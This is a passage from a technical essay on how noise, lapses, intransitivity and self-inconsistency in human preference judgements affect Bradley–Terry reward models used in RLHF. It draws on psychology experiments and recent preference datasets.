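Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept the 10% assumption and reported that human annotators made mistakes at rates between 5% and 10%. These rates are compatible with the assumption, since a 10% lapse rate would by itself produce 5% errors. But they are averages over all kinds of pairs, and evaluators who never lapsed but struggled with close pairs could produce the same averages. Annotators could also call two clips equal or impossible to compare, which probably removed some of the hardest pairs. Some apparent mistakes may reflect a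 different standard, since annotators penalised deaths in one game whose official score ignores them.

Items with known answers give a better estimate, because researchers can make them easy on purpose. The results vary widely. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a project in which annotators rated texts, some of them written to deserve a low rating. Average accuracy on these checks was over 97% in the final dataset, but only after the project had removed annotators who repeatedly failed and reassigned their work. The figure therefore applies to screened annotators.

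By contrast, *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had filtered participants in advance, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for judging long texts when the judgement may be subjective. The lapse rate may be lower than the 76% failure rate, because someone who skims a summary and misses the check might still notice which of two summaries is better. Still, the result suggests that careless answers are a much larger problem with long documents than with clips lasting a second or two.

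Image labelling falls between these extremes. *AltRA-Test* (2026) reports an average human accuracy of 94% on 300 pictures with known categories. Some of the errors presumably came from pictures that were hard to recognise, so the lapse rate was probably lower than 6%.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* screened out 151 of 972 judgements (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Two datasets with the same type of task could therefore have quite different lapse rates, depending on how strictly they were screened.

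None of these checks used pairwise comparisons, so they don't give a lapse rate that a developer could use directly in a reward model. But they suggest that errors probably don't vanish as the quality gap grows. If screened annotators still get 3% of deliberately easy items wrong, their answers can support a gap of at most about 3.5 with β = 1. A fixed lapse rate of 10% looks too high for carefully screened annotators and may be too low for unscreened crowdworkers reading long documents.

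### What one slip does to the fit

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the logistic loss as canonical. Under this loss, when the gap between the current rewards is large, the penalty for a label that contradicts them is roughly equal to the gap. At a fitted gap of 8, the penalty is 8.0 for a wrong label and 0.0003 for a correct one, so one wrong label adds as much to the total penalty as about 24,000 correct labels. The difference in how strongly the labels push on the rewards during fitting is smaller, but one wrong label still balances about 3,000 correct ones.

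When a person mistakenly picks the clearly worse of two responses, the fitting procedure shrinks the estimated quality gap between them or gives more weight to some feature of the worse response that could explain the choice. Mistakes on close pairs do less harm because the formula already assigns them a substantial probability.

Giving more weight to strong preferences can make this worse. *Llama 2* subtracts a margin from the reward gap before computing the penalty, with a larger margin for pairs that annotators rated as more distinct. The margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs that were easier to separate. But if an annotator clicks the wrong response and marks it "significantly better", the margin increases the penalty. With a fitted gap of 2 in favour of the other response, a margin of 1 would raise the penalty from 2.13 to 3.05.

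A flip-corrected loss includes lapses in the predicted probability. Ibarz and colleagues did this by replacing the formula's probability P with 0.9P + 0.05 when computing the penalty. Every answer then has a predicted probability of at least 5%, so the penalty for a single label can't exceed 3.0. At a fitted gap of 8, the gradient from a wrong label drops from almost 1 to 0.006, so the answer is in effect treated as a slip and barely changes the rewards. At a gap of 1, where a wrong answer could easily be a real judgement, the gradient only drops from 0.73 to 0.61.

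Label smoothing looks similar, but it keeps the logistic formula and softens the labels, so that a choice of A counts as, say, 95% for A and 5% for B. This stops the model from becoming extremely confident on the basis of one label. With standard loss, training keeps widening the estimated gap for a pair judged once unless something else limits it, whereas 5% smoothing stops the widening at a gap of 2.94.

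However, smoothing does not undo the effect of lapses, because the labels already contain about 5% errors and smoothing adds the equivalent of another 5%. The table below shows the gaps that each method would recover with unlimited data if evaluators had β = 1 and a lapse rate of 10%.

| True gap | Standard loss | 5% label smoothing | Flip-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1 |
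| 2 | 1.68 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.10 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.94 | 2.25 | 8 |

All three methods rank the options correctly here, because random lapses never make people choose the worse option more often than the better one. But the standard loss makes a gap of 8 look only slightly larger than a gap of 4, and label smoothing compresses both gaps further.

The flip-corrected loss recovers the quality gaps only if the lapse rate it assumes is correct, and even then it needs a lot of data to distinguish large gaps. People who lapse 10% of the time err on 6.6% of pairs with a gap of 4 and 5.0% of pairs with a gap of 8. Telling those rates apart would take roughly 800 answers.

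Assuming too many lapses has the opposite effect and makes the fitted gap too large. If evaluators never lapse but the loss assumes that they do so 10% of the time, a true gap of 2 becomes a fitted gap of about 2.5. At a true gap of 3, people choose the better option slightly more than 95% of the time, which is more often than the assumed lapse rate allows at any gap. The best fit is then an infinite gap, and the rewards stay finite only if something else limits them, such as the penalty on large rewards that Ibarz and colleagues added. A developer without a good estimate of the lapse rate could mix easy pairs with known answers into the ordinary work and use twice the error rate on those pairs as the estimate. This works only if evaluators do not recognise the easy pairs and take more care over them.

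## Hard-to-compare pairs and circular preferences

Allowing for lapses changes the shape of the error curve but still applies one curve to every pair. The second of the six claims is that pairs with equal reward gaps are equally hard, so the gap alone is enough to predict the error rate. Experiments contradict this fairly often, mostly by finding that people compare similar options more reliably than dissimilar ones with the same gap. It is more disputed whether people sometimes have circular preferences, which no set of scores could represent.

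### Similar options are easier to compare

In the 1960s Luce and Patrick Suppes credited the statistician Leonard Savage with a story about a child who cannot choose between a pony and a bicycle. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child still hesitates between the pony and the bicycle with the bell, but immediately chooses that bicycle over the plain one. The psychologist Amos Tversky later retold the story with a trip to Paris, the same trip with a small cash bonus, and a trip to Rome.

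The single-temperature model cannot describe this child. If the child picks the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, the model must give the two equal reward. It then predicts that the child will pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony as often as over the plain bicycle, which is nearly always. Yet the child's behaviour is sensible. The two bicycles differ only in the bell, so the choice between them is easy. Choosing between a bicycle and a pony means weighing speed against companionship, and a bell is too small an advantage to settle that.

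Preference data can contain both kinds of pair. If someone corrects a wrong date in a summary, almost every reader who notices will prefer the corrected version. But the correction may hardly change how often readers prefer that summary to one with a different structure and emphasis.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised a related objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. Suppose a listener picks a Debussy recording 60% of the time when it is paired with either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony, and is indifferent between the two Beethovens. Luce's rule implies that the listener will pick Debussy only 43% of the time when all three are available, although adding a second, nearly identical Beethoven should rarely draw the listener away from Debussy. The objection applies only to choices among three or more options. It matters to developers who ask evaluators to pick the best of several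 responses, some of which may be near-copies.

Tversky and J. Edward Russo tested the effect of similarity in 1969 with a question that has a right answer. They showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) reproduces the results for three of the rectangles. Two had equal areas but different shapes, and the third was slightly larger and close in shape to one of them. The inmates chose the larger rectangle 85% of the time when it was paired with the one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it was paired with the other, although the difference in area was the same.

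The log-odds are 1.73 for the first pair and 0.71 for the second. With equal gaps, β would have to be about two and a half times as high for the similar pair. If we fit a single temperature anyway, with equally many answers for each pair, the result is a compromise that matches none of them:

| Choice | Observed | Best fit with one temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Larger rectangle over the similar one | 85% | 78% |
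| Larger rectangle over the dissimilar one | 67% | 74% |
| Similar rectangle over the dissimilar one (equal areas) | 50% | 43% |

In the last row, the fit wrongly ranks the similar rectangle below the dissimilar one, although their areas are equal and the inmates split evenly between them. The similar rectangle loses more clearly to the largest one because the two are easy to compare, and this lowers its estimated area. A chatbot response could get too low a reward in the same way if evaluators often compared it with a slightly improved copy of itself.

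Unlike Case V and the logistic formula, Thurstone's full law can fit these results, because it lets the impressions of similar options rise and fall together, which makes errors in comparing them rarer.

### What one scale requires

Researchers can test for a single scale without knowing any rewards, by checking whether the choice rates on three pairs fit together. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, list three standard conditions. Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. The conditions then set a minimum for how often they choose A over C:

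- weak stochastic transitivity requires at least half the time;
- moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least the smaller of the other two rates;
- strong stochastic transitivity requires at least the larger of the two.

The single-temperature model satisfies all three and also determines the third rate exactly from the other two. Since reward gaps add, the odds multiply. If people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 for each of those pairs, so the model predicts that they choose A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time.

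| Requirement for A over C | If the other rates are 60% and 80% | If both are 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | at least 60% | at least 80% |
| Strong transitivity | at least 80% | at least 80% |
| Logistic formula | 86% | 94% |

A result other than 94% would not be very damaging, since a slightly different curve might fit. For example, Thurstone's Case V predicts 95%, and a lapse rate would lower the figure. But any curve that rises with the gap implies strong transitivity, because the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. If choices violate strong transitivity by more than chance allows, no such curve will fit, even with the lapse correction from the previous section. Either something besides the gap affects difficulty, or the answers come from more than one set of scores.

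### How often strong transitivity fails

He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer (2012), in which 21 Caltech students made thousands of choices between lotteries. The researchers tuned a high-risk lottery and a low-risk one to each student so that the student would choose each about half the time. They then offered slightly altered versions of both against other lotteries, including one that was clearly better than the low-risk lottery. The students chose this better lottery over the low-risk one 95% of the time, but over the high-risk one only 78% of the time. Strong transitivity requires the second rate to be at least 95% too. Female túngara frogs choosing between male calls show a similar pattern. Their rates were 63%, 84% and 69%, and strong transitivity requires the last to be at least 84%.

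Barbara Mellers and colleagues concluded in a 1992 review, which He and Natenzon quote, that choices often satisfy weak and moderate transitivity but frequently violate the strong form. In a 2006 review of choice experiments, written for economists, Jörg Rieskamp, Jerome Busemeyer and Mellers similarly described violations of the strong form as common and of the weak form as rare.

Some preference data nearly satisfy strong transitivity. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reports a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities as places to spend a semester. Leaving out "no preference" answers, the majority choices form a ranking without cycles. Strong transitivity holds in 18 of the 20 sets of three universities, and the two failures, of about five percentage points each, could easily be due to chance. The logistic formula also fits well. London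 beat Paris 67% of the time and Paris beat Stockholm 74% of the time, so the formula predicts that London would beat Stockholm 86% of the time, and it did so 88% of the time. Universities that offer the same programme probably differ in much the same respects, which may make all these comparisons about equally hard.

Most of the data pool answers from different people, which is a serious problem for reading failures of strong transitivity as evidence of hard comparisons. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. KitKats and fruit snacks might be hard to compare. Alternatively, some people might always want chocolate and others always want fruit, while most chocolate lovers prefer KitKat, in which case nobody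 would find any of the choices hard.

Si derives the choice rates that a mixed population could produce if every member satisfied strong transitivity, and tests them against two datasets, the snack experiment and a set of judgements about which images look more alike. In both, differences between people explained the failures better than differences in difficulty did, fitting more of the real data while ruling out more patterns that could have occurred by chance. Even the rectangle results could partly reflect such differences, if some inmates consistently saw one shape as larger and others saw it as smaller. The lottery experiment is less open to this objection because the researchers tuned the main pair to each student.

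When questions have right answers, differences in taste don't affect the responses, although people may still differ in how they misjudge. Benjamin Enke and Cassidy Shubatt (2023) asked people which of two lotteries had the higher expected value, meaning the average payout over many plays, instead of which they would choose. As Si explains, the error rate among pairs with the same difference in expected value then measures difficulty. Enke and Shubatt used these error rates to build an index of complexity. They found that people's ordinary choices between lotteries, across a large body of earlier experiments, were substantially noisier when the index was high. This is better evidence against the second claim than pooled preferences can provide, though lotteries require arithmetic and comparing two essays does not.

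### Do one person's preferences run in circles?

Violations of weak transitivity would be a more serious problem. If someone usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no scores can even put the options in the right order, whatever the temperatures.

Tversky reported such cycles in 1969. He offered students five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell in steps from $5.00 to $4.00. The chances looked almost the same in neighbouring gambles, so several students usually took the larger prize. The difference in chances was obvious between the two extreme gambles, and there the same students usually took the better chance. Each student judged every pair 20 times, so the cycles reflected repeated choices rather than single slips. But Tversky had selected these eight students from a group of 18 because they showed signs of such behaviour in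 a preliminary session, and he had designed the gambles to produce it. The result suggests that cycles can happen but does not show how common they are.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) questioned whether the cycles were real. A person's ranking could be consistent at every moment but change from one occasion to another. It might be A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time and C, A, B the rest. This person would pick A over B on two thirds of occasions, B over C on two thirds, and C over A on two thirds. The choice rates would form a cycle even though the person never had circular preferences.

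Shifting rankings can explain circular preferences only up to a limit. Any ranking of three options can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three rates cannot add up to more than 200%. Three rates of 66% are just within this limit, while three rates of 80% are far outside it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober used conditions like this to re-examine Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of apparently intransitive choice, and found that much of the data was consistent with shifting but transitive rankings.

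This reply defends transitive preferences but not the single-temperature model. The formula adds independent noise to fixed rewards, and no fixed rewards produce three rates of 67% in a circle. The model fits best when it gives all three options the same reward and treats every choice as a coin flip. That leaves out the person's definite ranking on each occasion, which a system could use if it had information about what made the ranking change.

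### One temperature per pair

If weak and moderate transitivity usually hold while strong transitivity often fails, a natural repair is to keep one score per option and let the noise vary between pairs. He and Natenzon study a formula of this kind, which H. M. Halff proposed in 1976:

P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)).

Here u is the value of an option, F is an increasing function such as the logistic function, and d is the distance between the options, meaning how different they are. If F is logistic, 1/d replaces β, so each pair has its own inverse temperature. Similar options have a small d and therefore a high inverse temperature. The model fits the rectangle data if d is 1 for the similar pair and about 2.45 for the dissimilar one.

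The distances are not completely free. They must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This is what produces moderate transitivity. The value gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and the distance is at most the sum of the two smaller distances. Dividing one sum by the other gives a number between the two original ratios, so the A–C ratio is at least as large as the smaller of them. He and Natenzon prove that the reverse also holds: any set of choice rates that satisfies moderate transitivity fits the formula for some values and distances. (Their version of the condition also excludes some exact ties, which no finite dataset could detect.)

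The triangle inequality keeps the formula testable. If a developer could pick any β for any pair, the model would fit every dataset that satisfies weak transitivity, including one in which people choose A over B and B over C 95% of the time but A over C only 51% of the time. Moderate transitivity rules out that dataset. He and Natenzon count the orderings of choice rates that each condition permits. Moderate transitivity permits less than a quarter as many as weak transitivity with four options, and less than one-seventeenth as many with five.

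A developer could use McFadden's nested logit model, a simpler version with only a few temperatures. It sorts options into groups. In He and Natenzon's terms, two options are a short distance apart if they are in the same group and a distance of 1 apart otherwise. In preference data, each group might contain drafts of one response, so evaluators would have a high β when comparing two of those drafts and a lower β when comparing unrelated responses.

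All of these models worsen the earlier ambiguity between β and the scale of the reward, because it now arises separately for each pair. If people choose A over B 67% of the time, the gap might be 0.7 at a distance of 1, or 1.7 at a distance of 2.45. Comparisons with other options narrow the possibilities but don't identify a single answer. Si points out that the difference matters for welfare, since people who choose B by mistake lose little in the first case and more than twice as much in the second. Enke and Shubatt could separate gap from difficulty because they knew the expected values. For chatbot responses, a developer has to find some other sign of difficulty.

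### Signs of difficulty in AI preference data

Shivam Singhal, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan take this approach in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), which they later developed under the name reliability-aware preference learning. They adjust the Bradley–Terry model according to how likely an evaluator's answer is to match what the evaluator really values. In effect, each comparison gets its own β, which is lower when there are signs that the comparison was hard. They tested the method where evaluators were likely to be unreliable, and report that the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

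Suppose, for example, that evaluators value an extra useful paragraph and the absence of a factual error at 1 unit of reward each. The paragraph is easy to see, so β is 1 and evaluators pick the better response 73% of the time. The error takes effort to find, so β is 0.25 and they pick the better response 56% of the time. If β is set to 1 for all pairs, the fitted reward is 1 for the paragraph but only 0.25 for accuracy. Using the correct β for each kind of pair gives a reward of 1 for both.

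But the learned reward also depends heavily on the developer's choice of β. If the developer guessed 0.1 instead of 0.25, accuracy would be valued at 2.5 units, more than twice what evaluators think it is worth. A test that checks only whether the reward model favours accurate responses would miss the mistake, because overcorrecting also improves the test result. As with biased labels, no positive β helps if most evaluators pick the inaccurate response.

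Lowering β for hard pairs and giving them less weight in training both treat them as less reliable, but only lowering β changes the gap that best fits a pair's labels. Suppose evaluators split 60 to 40 on a pair. Halving the weight of those labels reduces their influence relative to other data, but the best-fitting gap is still 0.41. Halving β doubles it to 0.81. Reweighting is the safer choice if the labels are of poor quality. A lower β is right if evaluators have trouble seeing which option is better and the true gap is larger than it looks.

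Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), object that methods such as DPO treat pairs on which annotators disagree the same as unanimous ones. Their method alternates between estimating each annotator's reliability and estimating the true preference for each pair, then gives more weight to the more consistent pairs. The method models each annotator's error rates as depending on which answer is correct, but not on how hard the pair is. An annotator who gets difficult pairs could therefore look less reliable than one who gets easy pairs. Disagreement is also an ambiguous sign of difficulty, because annotators will split over a pair whose options are nearly equal in value, one that is hard to compare, or one on which they want different things.

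Another option is to estimate β together with the reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) does this with conversations from the PRISM dataset, letting β depend on the annotator and the context. The estimated effects include an increase of 0.053 for men compared with the baseline group, an increase of 0.024 for people in full-time work, and a small positive effect of fluency in English. The confidence intervals are narrow, but they assume the model has the right form. These particular effects describe the annotators more than the pairs they judged.

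Response time seems a promising sign of difficulty because recording it costs almost nothing. Psychologists often model quick decisions as a process in which evidence accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If evidence for the better option accumulates at an average rate v and the thresholds are a distance a from the starting point, then in suitable units

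P(better option chosen) = σ(2av), and average decision time = (a/v) tanh(av),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Choices reveal only the product of a and v. Two people might both be right 88% of the time, one because the evidence is clear (a = 1, v = 1) and the other through patience with weaker evidence (a = 2, v = 0.5). Their average decision times would be 0.76 and 3.05, so the times distinguish people whom the choices do not. Shen Li and colleagues (2024) combined choices and response times in this way to estimate people's utilities. They found the times especially useful for strong preferences, where nearly everyone makes the same choice and the choices contain little information about strength.

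However, v should fall both when two options are close in value and when they are hard to compare. A slow answer could result from either, so response times would not separate u from d in He and Natenzon's formula. Long texts add another difficulty because evaluators may spend most of the time reading. An evaluator who takes four minutes to compare two long essays may have known which was better after the first paragraph of each.

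### Cycles in judgements of model outputs

It is hard to know how often people's judgements of AI outputs form cycles, because most preference datasets cannot show them. Detecting a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt, with every pair compared and preferably several answers from the same person, but a typical record has only two responses. OpenAI's evaluators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine responses at a time, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if the evaluator's judgements of the separate pairs would have formed one. There is therefore little direct evidence from people judging AI outputs, and the experiments with gambles do not show how often cycles would appear among ordinary responses.

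Researchers have much more data on the choices of language models, since they can ask a model the same question as often as they like. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four sets of 50 items. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a self-driving car dilemma, the city with the larger population, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

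For each set of three items, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choice rates fell short of strong transitivity. They compared the average shortfall with the average in simulated data, where the choice rate could be any increasing function of the difference between two items' overall win rates. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than chance would produce. This held when they looked at a single wording and order at a time. In one case, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

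The typical excess shortfall was about 9 percentage points for one model on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for another on city populations. Some of the inconsistency on factual questions came from particular items. One model's answers fit a mixture of rankings in which Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, was sometimes third and sometimes 41st. About 14% of the sets of three that included Denver violated strong transitivity, compared with 6% overall.

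Chawla and colleagues argue that the models have several internally consistent rankings and draw on different ones at different times, much as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued about people. A mixture of rankings generally predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. The paper acknowledges that it cannot distinguish a mixture from correlated noise, which Thurstone's law uses to represent easy comparisons between similar items. These results matter for preference data when a developer uses a language model as the evaluator, but they do not show that people judging the same items would be inconsistent in the same way.

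### Models without a single score

Developers who expect circular preferences can stop giving each response a single score. The most direct alternative is to train a network that takes two responses and returns the probability that people prefer the first. This pair model can represent any pattern of preferences, but it needs many more evaluations. Scoring 100 responses with a reward model takes 100 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 4,950. The pair model's output can also depend on the order in which it receives the two responses.

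Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid most of this cost by giving each response a short list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version response A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and response B has b₁ and b₂. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the order of presentation makes no difference. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, the ordinary difference in reward. Three responses form a cycle if their pairs of numbers, drawn as arrows of length 1, point 120 degrees apart. Each response then beats the next one around the circle with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that using long enough lists of numbers instead of pairs can reproduce any set of pairwise preferences. The network still needs only one evaluation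 per response.

The model was tested on cycles built from an AI system's ratings of responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It correctly predicted 100% of the held-out comparisons, while a standard reward model predicted 50% to 63%. This shows that the model can learn cycles, but it is not evidence that people's preferences contain them.

The model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Cycles cannot explain this improvement, because each item has one preferred and one rejected response, and a single score could in principle get every item right. The extra numbers may instead make the network easier to train.

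The results are less encouraging when Zhang and colleagues use the model to train chatbots. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, these chatbots had higher win rates than those trained with a standard reward model in all 12 comparisons. But their responses were always longer, and when the win rates were corrected for length, the chatbots did worse in 10 of the 12. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the judge favouring long responses.

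Okahara and colleagues measure how much a single score per item leaves out by splitting the log-odds for each pair into a difference between two scores and a remainder that circulates around sets of three. Under the single-temperature model, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A always add to zero, so there is no remainder. Their method shrinks the remainder towards zero unless the data clearly support it. They apply it to dominance contests between animals, but it would work for any comparisons that include enough complete sets of three.

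The log-odds can leave a remainder even when preferences are not circular. For Tversky and Russo's rectangles, the three log-odds add up to about 1.03 because some comparisons were harder than others, although people never preferred a smaller rectangle to a larger one. A general preference model would also fit these data, but it would learn a more complicated set of preferences than necessary, since one score per rectangle and one temperature per pair would be enough.

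Giving up the single score also makes it less clear what the AI system should aim for. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, there is no best response to train towards. One approach treats training as a game and looks for a system that no rival beats more than half the time. In this example, that system gives each response a third of the time. This is reasonable if people's preferences really are circular. But if the cycle came from sampling noise, or from pooling people who each had a clear favourite, the system would vary its responses at random when a better answer was available for each user.

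## The same person asked twice

Most of the choice rates above pool answers from different people, so they mix each person's inconsistency with differences between people. Asking the same person about the same pair again removes the differences between people. If the answer changes, the cause must be either noise or something that changed between the two occasions, such as the person's standard, their energy or the wording of the question. The single-temperature model allows only for noise. The third of the six claims is that repeated answers are independent draws at a fixed rate, which gives an exact prediction of how often people should give the same answer twice.

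### Expected self-agreement

Suppose an evaluator picks the better of two responses with probability p. The evaluator can give the same answer twice by being right both times, with probability p², or wrong both times, with probability (1 − p)². Adding these gives

self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

An evaluator who is right 88% of the time is right both times on 77.4% of repeated pairs and wrong both times on 1.4%, so they agree with themselves 79% of the time.

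| Reward gap, with β = 1 | Picks the better option | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |

We can also work backwards from self-agreement. If self-agreement on a pair is s, the evaluator gives their usual answer with probability (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2. Self-agreement does not show whether the usual answer is right, since an evaluator who is right 12% of the time has the same self-agreement (79%) as one who is right 88% of the time.

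An average over many pairs is less informative. A self-agreement of 79% could come from evaluators who give their usual answer 88% of the time on every pair, or from evaluators who are certain about 58% of the pairs and flip a coin on the rest, giving their usual answer only 79% of the time overall. Distinguishing these cases requires asking four times, because with three, evaluators would give identical answers on about 68% of pairs in either case. With four, the answers would split two against two on 7% of pairs if evaluators were equally inconsistent on every pair, and on 16% if they flipped coins on some.

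The highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting people's choices is usually above their rate of self-agreement, though self-agreement is sometimes treated as the limit. This is because self-agreement compares two noisy answers, whereas accuracy compares a prediction with only one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on clear preferences as approaching the evaluators' self-agreement of 73.9%. At that level of self-agreement, a model that always predicted an evaluator's usual answer could be right up to 85% of the time.

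### How often people repeat their answers

Developers seldom collect repeats because each one costs as much as a new comparison. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, point out that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in widely used datasets. They estimate that adding 5% repeats to a $5,000 job of 10,000 annotations would cost $250. Those repeats would be enough to measure average self-agreement to within a few percentage points, but not each person's self-agreement. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, yet even with 20, someone whose true self-agreement is 79% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%.

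Experiments with gambles give a rough benchmark. In two studies from 1989, one by Colin Camerer and one by Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, people changed between a quarter and a third of their choices when they faced the same question again.

Ten people judged chatbot responses twice for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and chose the same response both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If their answers were independent draws, they gave their usual answer between 68% and 80% of the time. Lapses alone probably don't explain this inconsistency, because about 30% of answers would have to be random to bring self-agreement on strong preferences down to the observed 74%.

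People may be more consistent when the task involves less of a value judgement. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators how similar two responses were, and repeated some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. It reports high self-agreement. Reversing the order is useful because someone who always picks the response on the left will then contradict themselves on every repeated pair, instead of looking perfectly consistent.

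*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking an annotator's stability by looking for circular answers instead of repeating questions. This avoids the risk that people remember their earlier answers, but it detects much less noise. An evaluator with β = 1 who compares three responses spaced 2 units apart produces a cycle only 3% of the time, but changes their answer on 21% of repeats of a pair with a gap of 2. Someone who flips a coin for every answer produces a cycle only a quarter of the time.

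### Changing scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who had effectively answered the same question twice. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses from their own conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. Neither analysis uses pairwise choices.

They found matches using a language model that converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, where 1 means identical, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores.

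| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These percentages are poor estimates of how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, so some of the other score differences may reflect real differences in quality. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs count as candidates. In a robustness check in the appendix, which applies the same two thresholds to a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% are inconsistent.

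The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases involved a person giving a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

The strictest test in the paper uses 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had caused the change:

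| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no opinion to report) | 25 (57%) | An ordinary reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference (an opinion formed on the spot) | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (a misread task or a careless score) | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
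| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

The 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and did not report how many exact repeats received similar scores. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to classify the cases, calling the changing scores a non-attitude if they could not think of a reason to care about the exchange. It is unsurprising, then, that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other generic exchanges fell into that category. Some people might have used the scale differently on different occasions. PRISM also shows several responses side by side, so a score could depend on the other responses.

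A person's scores can change without changing which response they prefer. Someone who scores response A at 90 on Monday and 70 on Thursday, and B at 40 both times, prefers A on both days. But if two responses have close scores, a five-point shift could reverse the preference and still count as consistent under the 15-point rule.

The three PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent test framing, the effect of wording on judgement. People's two scores were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of 281 observations. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, but 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0. This is better evidence of inconsistency than the overall figure, but three pairs are too few to generalise from. A reader might also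 see a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating). The more consistent half of annotators gave scores about 13 points higher. In simulated panels of five, using only this half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Symmetric noise around a shared reward would not explain such a bias.

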